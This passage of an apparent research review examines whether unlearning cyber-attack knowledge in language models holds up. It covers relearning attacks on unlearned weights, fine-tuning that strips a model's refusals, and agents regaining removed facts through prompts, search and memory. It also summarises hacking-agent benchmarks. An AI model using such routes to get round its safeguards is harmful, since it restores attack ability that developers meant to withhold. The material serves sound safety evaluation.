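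The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind on removed subjects and gained less from the recovery test. The second trend comes partly from the design, as the researchers acknowledge, because the recovery text stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training text grew with the model. According to the table of training sizes, the recovery text equaled about a fifth of the original cyber text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a bigger budget could recover more. The results for the two largest sizes come from one training run each.

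GRAM's evidence about attack capability is indirect. Its cyber texts are arXiv research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. To show which words become harder to predict without the module, the researchers use a sentence that defines how often an attack makes a machine-learning model misclassify its input. A model could predict such sentences badly and still find a flaw in a web server. The general training text also included 2.4 billion tokens of code in languages other than Lisp, and any exploits in that code would have helped train the core.

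### What relearning costs an attacker

A defender of unlearning can accept all these results and reply that relearning still takes data, money and skill, which many attackers lack.

Restoring an unlearned model's knowledge can take very little data. Five relevant texts were enough to undo the unlearning in Zephyr-7B, and ordinary instruction data partly undid it in newer models. A model trained on filtered data is better protected because it may need hundreds of millions of tokens on the right subject. In biology, such text is fairly specialized, and researchers have to register to obtain the WMDP forget set. Security write-ups, tool manuals and exploit code are plentiful online, so an attacker could probably collect them more easily.

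Training takes little computation in either case. It requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. One H100, a common data-center chip, would take around nine hours at a realistic speed. The time grows in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times larger would take a few days.

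The skill needed to restore the knowledge is an obstacle for the unskilled attackers that Li and colleagues most want to stop. But if the weights are open, one skilled person can restore the knowledge and post the result, which a beginner can download as easily as the original. Unlearning an open-weight model therefore delays beginners until a restored version appears, and gives little protection against a capable criminal group or a government, either of which can do the training itself.

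The reply is much stronger for a closed model whose customers can only send prompts, because they could recover the knowledge only through prompting. It is weaker for companies that let customers fine-tune a private copy. These companies can screen the training data for hazardous text, but the experiments with retain-set texts and instruction data show that harmless data can also restore what unlearning hid, so they would have to retest each customer's model after fine-tuning.

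The effort needed to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge depends on how much of it the attacker wants. *Deep Ignorance* measured relearning of a whole subject, but an intruder targeting one kind of router needs only the material on that router. If that material is short enough to fit in the prompt, the intruder may not need to train the model, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied there.

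## Whether an agent can regain the knowledge while it works

A multiple-choice test measures what a model can answer from its weights alone. An agent also reads new text as it works, including the user's instructions, the files on the machine, the output of its own commands and perhaps the web. Any of these can supply a fact that unlearning removed, without a change to the weights.

### Where an agent can find a missing fact

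Each source restores a different kind of fact. The examples in the table are harmless.

| Source | What it can restore | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Anything the user knows and thinks to include | The layout of an unusual file format | Whatever the user doesn't know |
| Manuals and source code on the machine | How the installed tools work and what a given program does | The option that makes an archiving command unpack into another folder | Facts about software that isn't there |
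| Web search | Facts that someone has published | Which version of a library fixed a known bug | Unpublished facts, and facts the agent can't describe well enough to search for |
| Stored memory | Facts and methods from earlier tasks | That a certain server rejects files above a certain size | Anything the agent hasn't met before |
| Trial and error | How this particular system behaves | Whether a login form treats capital letters as different | Background facts that the system's responses don't reveal |

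Command syntax is about the easiest knowledge for an agent to regain. Some WMDP-Cyber questions are about what a security tool is for or how to set it up, and an agent with the tool installed can usually find the answer in its help page. Unlearning such facts lowers the model's knowledge score, but the agent only has to run one extra command to look them up.

Knowledge is harder to regain when the agent doesn't realize it needs it. An agent that has forgotten that a certain kind of programming mistake is exploitable has no reason to look it up, so it may read past the faulty line. Unlearning could therefore harm an agent's ability to notice flaws more than its ability to exploit a flaw that someone has pointed out.

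### Why perfect deletion would not be enough

Shumailov and colleagues argued, using the example of a tiger, that a model can rebuild even a perfectly deleted concept if it keeps the facts the concept is built from. They call these facts "axioms" and the concepts built from them "theorems". In their other example, a model has never seen the word for a dangerous substance. If the user describes the substance's properties under an invented name, and the model still knows enough ordinary chemistry, it can work out the rest.

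They also distinguish unlearning for privacy from unlearning meant to stop a model from doing something. A model that behaves as if it had never seen certain records fully achieves the first purpose, but it can completely fail at the second because it may still be able to do the task with the right prompt.

In security, the axioms are mostly ordinary programming concepts. An unskilled user couldn't supply the description that the argument requires, but an agent partly removes that obstacle because the user only has to direct it to the target. A vulnerable program's source code fully describes the flaw, and a published write-up describes both the flaw and how to exploit it.

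Shumailov and colleagues expect the input and output filters they recommend to have limits too. Whether a text is harmful depends on context, and a user can split a forbidden request into pieces that each look innocent. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which information is worth pursuing. These problems are worse for an agent in security work, because administrators and intruders read the same help pages.

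### The open-book test

If the argument is right, a model that never learned a subject will still answer questions about it when given the relevant text. *Deep Ignorance* tested this in biology with its filtered models. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without help, and hard for a nonexpert without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

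The filtered models and the model trained on unfiltered data did well on the open-book version. With circuit breaking added, the filtered models mostly failed to answer correctly, even though the abstract in the prompt contained the answer. These models also resisted prompts containing 16 other questions with their answers. But no model resisted the combination of further training on hazardous text and the abstract in the prompt.

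Filtered models are the closest available approximation to perfect deletion, so their open-book success is good evidence for the argument. However, the test only measured reading, with questions designed to be trivial once the abstract was available. Using a newly read technique on an unfamiliar program is much harder than finding a fact in a paragraph. The models were also small and had no training in following instructions or using tools. Larger models generally learn better from their input, so they would probably benefit more from the same text.

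The change of subject from biology to cyber also matters. An agent that reads how a command works can run it in the next step to check whether it understood correctly, whereas someone who reads a fact about a virus still has months of laboratory work ahead.

### When unlearning blocks the supplied fact

Methods other than circuit breaking can also stop a model from using what it reads. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B to make them forget biographies of invented authors. They then asked the models about those authors with and without a passage containing the answer. All six methods made the models worse at using the passage. In one example, the passage stated that an author grew up in Karachi, but Gemma answered Tokyo after NPO and repeated a meaningless syllable after RMU.

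Peng and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. It penalizes the model's behavior on the forget set, and that penalty carries over to the same content when it appears in the prompt. Their remedy, context-aware unlearning, adds a term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(w) = -\lambda_f L_f(w) + \lambda_r L_r(w) + \lambda_c\,D(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are its prediction errors on the forget and retain sets. Training minimizes $\mathcal{J}$, which raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The last term, which uses $D(w)$, is new. The researchers pair each question about the forgotten material with a passage that contains the answer, and $D(w)$ measures how far the model's predicted answers are from the original model's when both can read the passage. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure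 of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The three $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms.

The table shows scores for three of the methods, as judged by another language model, where 1 is best.

| Model and method | No passage | With the passage | With the passage, context-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
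| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

UNDIAL trains the model toward altered answers instead of away from the true ones. It left models best able to use a passage but removed the least knowledge. RMU removed the most and left them unable to use the passage. The context-aware version of RMU could use the passage normally but still scored only 0.01 without it, so a model can lose almost all recall of a subject without losing the ability to read about it.

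These experiments used fictional authors that the models had learned about through brief fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues also trained for up to 20 passes over the data, instead of the benchmark's standard five, which may have made the disruption worse. Still, the result for RMU is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that an RMU model produced gibberish when asked about exploiting a browser.

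A developer therefore faces a trade-off. If the knowledge is absent, the model resists retraining but can use whatever a prompt or search supplies. If the developer instead disrupts how the model handles the whole subject, supplied text is less useful, but most of the knowledge is still in the weights, and brief retraining can make it usable again. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gives some of both kinds of protection. In the open-book test, only an attacker who could retrain the model defeated that combination, so it looks more promising for closed models than for open-weight ones.

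A model that can't use supplied text about exploits also can't help an administrator understand a security bulletin. Peng and colleagues developed their remedy for legitimate users, such as someone asking about a document they own. A company selling a security assistant would have the same reason to adopt it, but doing so would also restore an attacker's ability to use supplied text.

The effect of disruption on an agent would depend on what the agent reads. The cyber forget set consists of texts about hacking, so a web page explaining an exploit would probably trigger the disruption, while the target's own source code might not. The agent could then fail whenever it looked something up but still work well from the target's code. If unlearning has damaged the model more broadly, supplying text helps little. Xu and colleagues found that putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt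 could not restore a model whose general abilities had collapsed, although brief retraining could.

### Unlearned models with search and memory

The open-book tests give the model the right passage, whereas an agent has to find it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*) made the four-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-4B forget facts about real public figures, then ran it as an agent with tools such as web search. The scores below give the percentage of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. "All probes" combines plain questions, fill-in-the-blank items and prompts designed to extract the answer.

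| Unlearning method | Plain questions, without → with tools | All probes, without → with tools | All probes with tools, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 → 79.8 | 57.7 → 74.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 38.1 → 39.8 | 45.8 → 61.1 | 51.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 56.9 → 74.8 | 51.1 → 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Refusal training | 35.9 → 41.7 | 42.9 → 67.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO | 27.5 → 78.3 | 44.6 → 68.6 | 47.5 |

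Unlearning with NPO halved the model's recall, but with tools the model answered plain questions almost as well as the original model with tools, and much better than the original did from memory. Gradient ascent and refusal training were better at preventing this recovery on plain questions, where tools added only a few points, but they were much less effective across all the probes. On a test about copyrighted books, NPO lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

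Chen and colleagues then trained the models not to look for the forgotten facts. During this training, the model works on questions with simulated search tools, and another language model scores the whole record of each attempt. A refusal or an uninformative reply earns 1 point, looking for the target without revealing the answer loses 0.5, and revealing the answer loses 2. A separate set of ordinary tasks rewards normal tool use, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools.

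Although the training lowered every score in the last column, the NPO agent still got 58.3 on plain questions, about twice its score without tools. The training also teaches a model to avoid a subject, so it is closer to refusal training than to knowledge removal. Chen and colleagues assume an adversary who chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model, yet nothing stops an adversary from retraining an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, further and brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, with no loss of general ability.

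Avoidance would also be hard to define in security. A question about a public figure is easy to recognize, but an agent looking up why a program crashed might be trying to repair the program or attack it.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tried to measure the routes separately. They used three methods to make two models, each with about eight billion parameters, unlearn ten of 200 invented authors. They compared the models answering alone, with a store of memories, with a search tool covering local web pages, and with both. They scored the answers by word overlap with the correct answer.

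Adding memory raised the score on the forgotten authors in five of the six cases, by as much as 13 points. The search tool instead lowered the average score across the six cases, from 29.7% to 12.9% on the forgotten authors and from 34.9% to 17.3% on the authors the models were supposed to remember.

Neither result shows much about recovering deleted facts. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark that puts every author's facts in memory and on the web pages, but according to a note on their main diagram, the stores they used contained nothing about the forgotten authors. If the note is right, no search could have found the answers. Memory might then have raised scores by retrieving text about other authors, because an answer written in the same style as that text shares more words with the correct one.

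The drop with search looks like a failure to use the tool. One of the two models, Qwen3-8B, gave empty answers to between 24% and 58% of the questions, and once answered a question about one author with another's life. Lin and colleagues never ran the original models with search, so it is unclear whether unlearning caused these failures or the models were already poor at searching. The experiment does show that a low score from an unlearned agent can mean that the agent is broken. The ranking of unlearning methods can also reverse. The method that left Qwen3-8B with the lowest score on the forgotten authors when it answered alone left it with the highest when it had both memory and search.

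### What looking things up adds to hacking agents

All the recovery experiments so far involve answering questions. Supplied knowledge has so far made less difference in hands-on security tasks. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) gave a hacking agent a library of 1,298 write-ups in which people explain how they solved past capture-the-flag tasks. They left out write-ups from the competition series that supplied their 200 test tasks, so the agent could learn methods but not look up solutions.

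In this agent, a planner divides the task and hands each part to an executor. At each handover, the software turns the part into a search query, retrieves documents and checks whether they are relevant. It then drafts a hint and checks whether the documents support it and whether it answers the query. If the documents are irrelevant or the hint doesn't answer the query, it rewrites the query and tries again. The table compares this agent's solve rates, in percent, with those of a similar agent that had no library.

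| Model | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A better search method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate to 22.0%. That is six more tasks than without the library, and chance could account for most of these differences. The choice of material mattered about as much as having a library at all. The model solved 17.5% of the tasks with a library of code snippets, 16.0% with ready-made attack code, and 15.5% with all three collections, so the wrong material may have lowered its success rate. Retrieval was also unreliable. Only 43.8% of the retrieved documents passed the relevance check, and 72.7% of the drafted hints failed the check against the documents.

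The library did help in some cases. Of the agents compared, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the library solved a task involving a broken version of an old cipher. The retrieved write-ups described similar mistakes, several of them in other ciphers, and the model applied the idea to this one. This is a small hands-on example of a model combining supplied text with what it already knows, as Shumailov and colleagues describe.

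Wallace and colleagues found even less benefit from web browsing. They trained gpt-oss to solve capture-the-flag tasks with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. The trained model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it progress only 4% of the time. But in biology, browsing was one of the main reasons the model improved. The biology tests consisted mostly of questions, which a web page can answer directly, while the security tasks required the model to take actions.

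Neither experiment used an unlearned model, so the small gains don't show that an unlearned agent would also gain little. The tested models may have gained little because they already knew most of what the write-ups teach, in which case a model that had lost this knowledge might gain a lot. The results are equally consistent with tasks that never depended much on such knowledge. They do show that access to text doesn't automatically make a model more skilled, at least for models from 2024 and 2025.

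Information about the particular target seems to help more than general reading. In simulated networks that required an agent to chain several steps, every model Wallace and colleagues tested scored 0% without hints. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 real, publicly documented flaws and found them very sensitive to the guidance in their input and poor at working from incomplete information. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) ran two agents on 70 test systems and found that they could exploit more flaws when told what was wrong than they could find alone. Giving them security knowledge also reduced the number of flaws they overlooked, which suggests that text can restore some of the ability to notice flaws as well as to exploit them.

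Stored memory also appears to matter. In *Co-RedTeam* (2026), a hacking agent performed substantially worse without its record of earlier tasks. An unlearned agent that kept such a record could gradually use it to replace the knowledge it had lost, and changing the model's weights would not erase that record.

Trial and error depends on how well the agent interprets the results. *HackWorld* (2025) found that agents attacking websites often found useful clues, such as files left on the server, but didn't use them. When uncertain, they repeated actions that had already failed. Newer models did better in *Co-RedTeam*, which gave them up to 20 rounds to attempt an exploit and revise the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept improving until about the 17th round, while the later Gemini 3 Pro reached its best result by about the 13th. If newer models need fewer attempts to learn from a target, a fact missing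 from the weights will hinder them less.

### Whether the attacker needs the model to search

If an agent can find the missing information with a search tool, so can a person. *Deep Ignorance* makes this point about its own open-book result and concludes that the model would probably add little in such cases.

When the user only wants information, a model that finds and summarizes a public web page saves time but gives them nothing they couldn't have found themselves. This also undermines part of the case for unlearning, because deleting an easily found fact from a model would protect very little even if nobody could restore it.

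The argument that people could find the same information with a search engine is much weaker for an agent, because the person running it wants a working attack. A beginner can find a write-up about a flaw and still be unable to adapt the code to a different version of the software or understand why it failed. The agent does that work, and can look up dozens of small facts that the user didn't know were needed. The Anthropic engineers without security training could have searched the web themselves, but Mythos Preview produced the working exploit. How much an agent adds to a search engine therefore depends on how well it can use what it finds.

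Unlearning remains more useful for knowledge that no single page contains. Wallace and colleagues suspect that many harmful capabilities come more from combining a great deal of knowledge about the world than from reasoning. An experienced attacker's sense of which part of a large program is likely to be weak may be an example. A model could absorb it from thousands of texts, but an agent that had lost it would have trouble finding it through a search.

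The developer of a closed model can also control what the agent looks up. *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model and storing it in a database that the model can read only when it is working for trusted users, such as security professionals. In cyber security, this works only if the developer also restricts the agent's web access, because so much of the material is public. Users of an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool or document collection.

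## How far hands-on attacks depend on the removed knowledge

An agent that can neither remember a fact nor look it up is hindered only in attacks that require that fact. Some attacks, such as the Cybench task MOTP, require very few facts.

### Four ingredients of an attack

The table divides what an attacker needs into four ingredients and compares each with what WMDP-Cyber tests.

| Ingredient | Example | Does WMDP-Cyber test it? | Could unlearning remove it without harming ordinary coding? |
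|---|---|---|---|
| Recallable facts | What a certain security tool is for | Yes, in many questions | Probably, if the forget set covers them |
| General programming and debugging | Reading a login page's code, or repairing a script that crashed | Partly, in questions about code and data | No, because this is ordinary coding |
| Specialized exploit technique | Adapting a known type of attack to one particular program | Partly, since the model only has to recognize the right method among four options | Only in part, because programmers need much of the same understanding to fix flaws |
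| Planning over many steps | Choosing which lead to follow and when to give it up | No | No, because every long task requires it |

Facts are the best target for unlearning, and current models know most of the textbook ones. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) reports that language models reached or approached expert level on 276 of 345 points of security knowledge, mostly facts and concepts. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) found that the strongest models scored close to 100% on general security tests, but no model scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring one manufacturer's security products. An attacker facing such a product would need these configuration details. Unlearning has little to remove here because models know these details least, and the manufacturer's manual may supply the ones they lack.

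Knowing a fact is also different from thinking of it at the right moment. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from people's accounts of how they solved past tasks. They asked models about each one twice, with and without answer options. GPT-4o got 87.8% right with the options and 50.7% without them. Guessing explains little of the gap, since correcting for it lowers the first figure only to about 84%. Strict grading may explain some of it, because an open answer counted only if it would have worked without any changes. All five models compared, which date from 2024 or earlier, showed a similar drop.

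An attack is more like the version of the test without answer options, because the model isn't given a list of possible methods. A model can therefore score points on a multiple-choice test using knowledge that it might not use in an attack, and removing that knowledge would lower the score more than the solve rate. The error could also go the other way, because unlearning might stop a model from thinking of a technique unprompted but leave it able to recognize the technique in a list.

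### Where hacking agents fail

Records of failed attacks show what the agent lacked. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 unsuccessful runs by five hacking agents. They counted a capability gap if the agent had identified the right attack but couldn't carry it out, for instance because it got a command wrong. They counted a planning failure if it had used its tools successfully but then lost track of the attack.

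| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something it had found earlier | 18% |
| Committed too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Explored too much or too little | 12% |
| Completed single steps but didn't connect them | 12% |

At most 16% of the failures came from missing security knowledge in the narrow sense, and that 16% also includes cases of misread output. Syntax errors also reflect missing knowledge, but documentation can supply it. When Deng and colleagues gave one of the agents the missing tool documentation, its solve rate on 104 web security tasks rose from 27% to 38%.

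The main cause of failure depended on the length of the attack. On the web tasks, which usually take one to three steps, capability gaps caused 68% of the failures. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, planning problems caused 79%.

These figures describe agents that still had their security knowledge, so they don't show how the agents would perform without it. When few failures come from missing knowledge, that knowledge may be unimportant, or the agents may already have enough of it. For example, almost no runs failed because the model couldn't read English, but a model that lost that ability would solve no tasks.

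Knowledge may also become the main limit once planning improves. Deng and colleagues built an agent that estimates how hard each line of attack is and abandons the hopeless ones. Planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes another agent that tracks its own progress better. Its few remaining failures were mostly on expert-level tasks that combine several flaws and require knowledge of a software framework's internals.

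*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reports conflicting evidence. Adding a memory of what the agent had already covered didn't help either of the two systems tested. In the failures the researchers could inspect, the agent often had the evidence it needed in its own record but didn't act on it. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement, since an agent that plans well enough to reach the hardest tasks will meet more obscure requirements.

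An experiment by Ji and colleagues comes closer to testing removal. They built an agent on GPT-4 Turbo with a library of capture-the-flag techniques and an improved set of tools, then removed each in turn. On 100 fairly easy tasks, the full agent solved 73, compared with 59 without the library and 61 without the better tools. On 200 harder tasks, it solved 18, compared with 13 without the library and 8 without the better tools. The supplied knowledge mattered on both sets, but the tools mattered more on the harder one. Removing the library left intact everything the model had learned in training.

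Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private challenges built around custom network protocols and purpose-made cryptography. Frontier models now solve some challenges that models previously could not solve. No training text could have described these protocols, so the models must have worked out how the protocols behave. They may still have relied on general knowledge of how such designs tend to fail.

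### Adding security text

Researchers have also trained models on more security text or given them more practice at attacks. The results are only indirect evidence about the effect of removal. If the extra training improves a model's attacks, the model had too little of that knowledge or practice. But a model that doesn't improve may already have had enough, and removing what it had could still weaken its attacks.

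In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) collected vulnerability records, catalogs of attack methods, detection rules and defensive guidance, and had a language model rewrite them as lessons, explanations, and questions with answers. They trained two Qwen3 models on this additional text, then gave the models general and security-related instruction training.

The average score on 13 security measures, mostly multiple-choice, rose from 48.6% to 61.7% for the model with eight billion parameters and from 54.6% to 63.2% for the one with 32 billion. More than a quarter of the smaller model's average gain came from one threat-intelligence task, where its score rose from 9.4% to 57.3%. On a task closer to attacking, which requires telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version, the smaller model's score rose only from 13% to 15% when it reasoned step by step.

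Ovadia and colleagues say that they did not comprehensively evaluate tool use or long agent tasks, and that their results show improved knowledge and analysis. The text therefore raised the kind of scores that unlearning researchers use, but there is no evidence either way about its effect on solve rates. A 13-point change in a knowledge score, whether a rise from reading or a fall from unlearning, is therefore weak grounds for inferring a change in attack capability.

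The text may still have had an indirect effect. Ovadia and colleagues gave the original and the security-trained models the same further training on specific security tasks, and the security-trained models improved more. These tasks included spotting vulnerable functions and classifying flaws, but not breaking into systems. If the pattern extends to attacks, removing knowledge could make it harder to train a model to carry them out well, even if the immediate loss of ability is small.

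### Adding practice and attempts

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, added practice. They turned 658 old capture-the-flag challenges into working environments and had two strong open-weight models attempt them. They then trained Qwen3 models to imitate 486 of the successful runs, each a full record of commands, output and reasoning. The table shows solve rates for the 32-billion-parameter version, the same model that Ovadia and colleagues used at that size.

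| Set of tasks | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, high-school level (91 tasks) | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF, university level (192 tasks) | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench, professional level (40 tasks) | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All 323 tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% |

A few hundred examples are a small amount of training, and the solve rate was still rising steadily as the researchers added more. The model probably already had much of the necessary knowledge and learned how to use it. But the examples may also have taught it new techniques, because they came from other models, some of which had hints while producing them.

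An attacker could train an unlearned open-weight model on successful runs instead of security texts, and might regain much of the solve rate without restoring the knowledge score. A retest with multiple-choice questions would miss the change. The model trained on successful runs and the MiST model both started from the same Qwen3 model, so testing the first on WMDP-Cyber and the second on capture-the-flag tasks would show how much knowledge scores and solve rates can diverge.

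Zhuo and colleagues tested six models on 658 challenges, with and without hints. The hints were published solutions to the same challenges, with the flags removed. On average, the models solved 168 challenges without hints and 217 with them. Only 150 challenges had a matching solution, so the hints seem to have turned failure into success on about a third of those. Shao and colleagues got a much smaller effect from a library that left out solutions to the test tasks. The most useful knowledge was about the particular target, and no forget set can include the flaws in every program an attacker might choose.

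Published solutions also complicate tests of unlearning on public challenges. A model may have read the answers during training, so unlearning could lower its solve rate by erasing remembered solutions without affecting its ability to attack new targets. *Big Enough to Break Out* recommends measuring progress on targets whose answers no model has read.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, added no outside knowledge at all. They asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and solved 58% of 36 high-school-level tasks with one attempt at each. The attacker had five options:

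- Let the agent try each task several times.
- Allow more rounds of commands within an attempt.
- Have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure.
- Train the model on its own successful runs.
- Have the model redesign the steps the agent follows.

Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the solve rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Part of that gain comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Self-training on only 33 successful runs also worked. After five passes over those runs, the model did better on tasks it hadn't practiced, but after ten its solutions became less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

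None of these options gives the model outside security knowledge, so the extra successes came from knowledge and skill it already had. An attacker with an unlearned model could use the same options to make up for a moderate loss, but they would help less if the model lacked something it couldn't work out by trial and error.

### Whether knowledge scores rank attackers correctly

If hands-on ability depended mainly on the kind of knowledge WMDP-Cyber tests, models that score higher on it should also solve more hands-on tasks. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta tested four open-weight models on WMDP-Cyber and three hands-on benchmarks, which allows a small comparison. Each hands-on result is based on ten attempts.

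| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Guided steps completed, Hack The Box | Exploits completed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

On Cybench the order is reversed. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest knowledge score and solved the fewest tasks, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score and solved the most, even though it sometimes described a strategy instead of carrying it out. Meta's researchers suspect this was a mild form of refusal. The last column, from Meta's private exploit-writing tasks, doesn't help compare the models because every model solved one or two.

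The models rank in nearly the same order on Hack The Box, a training platform with deliberately vulnerable machines, as on the knowledge test, though none took over any of the ten machines. The researchers told the agent what kinds of flaws were present and which steps to complete. If it failed a step, they gave it the correct result and let it continue. This guidance removes most of the planning and leaves a series of short problems that are more like test questions than a whole attack is. Together, the two results fit the idea that knowledge helps with single steps, while a complete attack depends more on other abilities.

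Four models are too few to establish this. A random ordering of the four would match their WMDP-Cyber ranking at least as closely as the Hack The Box results do about one time in six, and a difference of four Cybench tasks could also be chance. The models also differ in programming skill, size and willingness to attack, as well as in what they know. The comparison does show that, across different models, a lower WMDP-Cyber score doesn't reliably identify the weaker agent.

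### From advice to execution

Two studies by the research organization RAND show what changed when AI systems began to carry out attacks as well as advise on them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. Everyone attempted challenges that formed three complete attacks.

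AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed an attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technically experienced participants. The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit of that size. Novices gained most on the opening questions, where the AI may have given them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

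Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stalled.

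Execution seems to have been a larger obstacle for the novices than missing facts, since a chatbot should have been able to supply many of those facts. It could explain a tool or a type of flaw, but the novices still had to run the commands, interpret the errors and decide what to do next. Refusals could also explain why the chatbot didn't help more. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests.

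The retest used newer models and also ran them as agents. Running the 2025 models as agents, or the 2026 models as chatbots, would separate the effects of these two changes. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had left behind on a target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would be on a fresh system.

The retest offers some support to both sides of the unlearning debate. Execution clearly matters, and unlearning doesn't target it. But the user supplied no security knowledge, so if the task required facts that were hard to look up, removing them from the model could still have left a novice stuck.

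### How small losses multiply

A simple model shows when missing facts would make a large difference. Suppose an attack requires $m$ of the removed facts, and the agent recovers each one with probability $r$, whether by remembering it, working it out or looking it up. If these recoveries are independent and the attack fails without all of them, the solve rate is

$$p = p_0\,r^m$$

where $p_0$ is the solve rate before unlearning. With $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

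$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent might solve an attack 30% of the time before unlearning removes three facts the attack requires. If it recovers each fact with probability 0.9, its solve rate falls to $0.3 \times 0.9^3$, or 21.9%. At a recovery probability of 0.3, the rate falls to 0.8%. The table also shows the effect of ten attempts under two assumptions.

| Chance of recovering each fact | One attempt | Ten independent attempts | Ten attempts, same facts missing every time |
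|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing lost) | 30% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 21.9% | 92% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 8% | 3% |

When the agent recovers most of the removed facts, unlearning lowers its success rate on a single attempt by more than a quarter, but given ten independent attempts, it succeeds almost as often as it would have without unlearning. When it recovers few, it rarely succeeds even with ten attempts. The effect also depends on how many removed facts the attack requires. If an attack required ten instead of three, the solve rate at a recovery rate of 0.9 would fall to about 10%. Unlearning would make no difference to an attack that required none.

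A fall in the knowledge score is not enough to determine $r$ or $m$, because $r$ also depends on the agent's tools and reasoning, and $m$ depends on the target and may be zero on one task and ten on the next.

The facts are probably not independent. A single web page may contain all three, so the agent would find either all of them or none, and the multiplier would be closer to $r$ than to $r^3$. With $r = 0.3$, the solve rate would then be 9% instead of 0.8%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an agent finds another way in that doesn't require a missing fact.

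The attempts are probably not independent either. A model that can't work out a fact on its first attempt may fail on all ten for the same reason. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which each fact is either always available or always missing for a given task. Wei and colleagues found that the benefit of repeated attempts shrank as the number grew, and that agents sometimes got stuck issuing the same command repeatedly. But an agent that rewrites its instructions after a failure has a better chance the next time, so ten attempts could also achieve more than the formula predicts.

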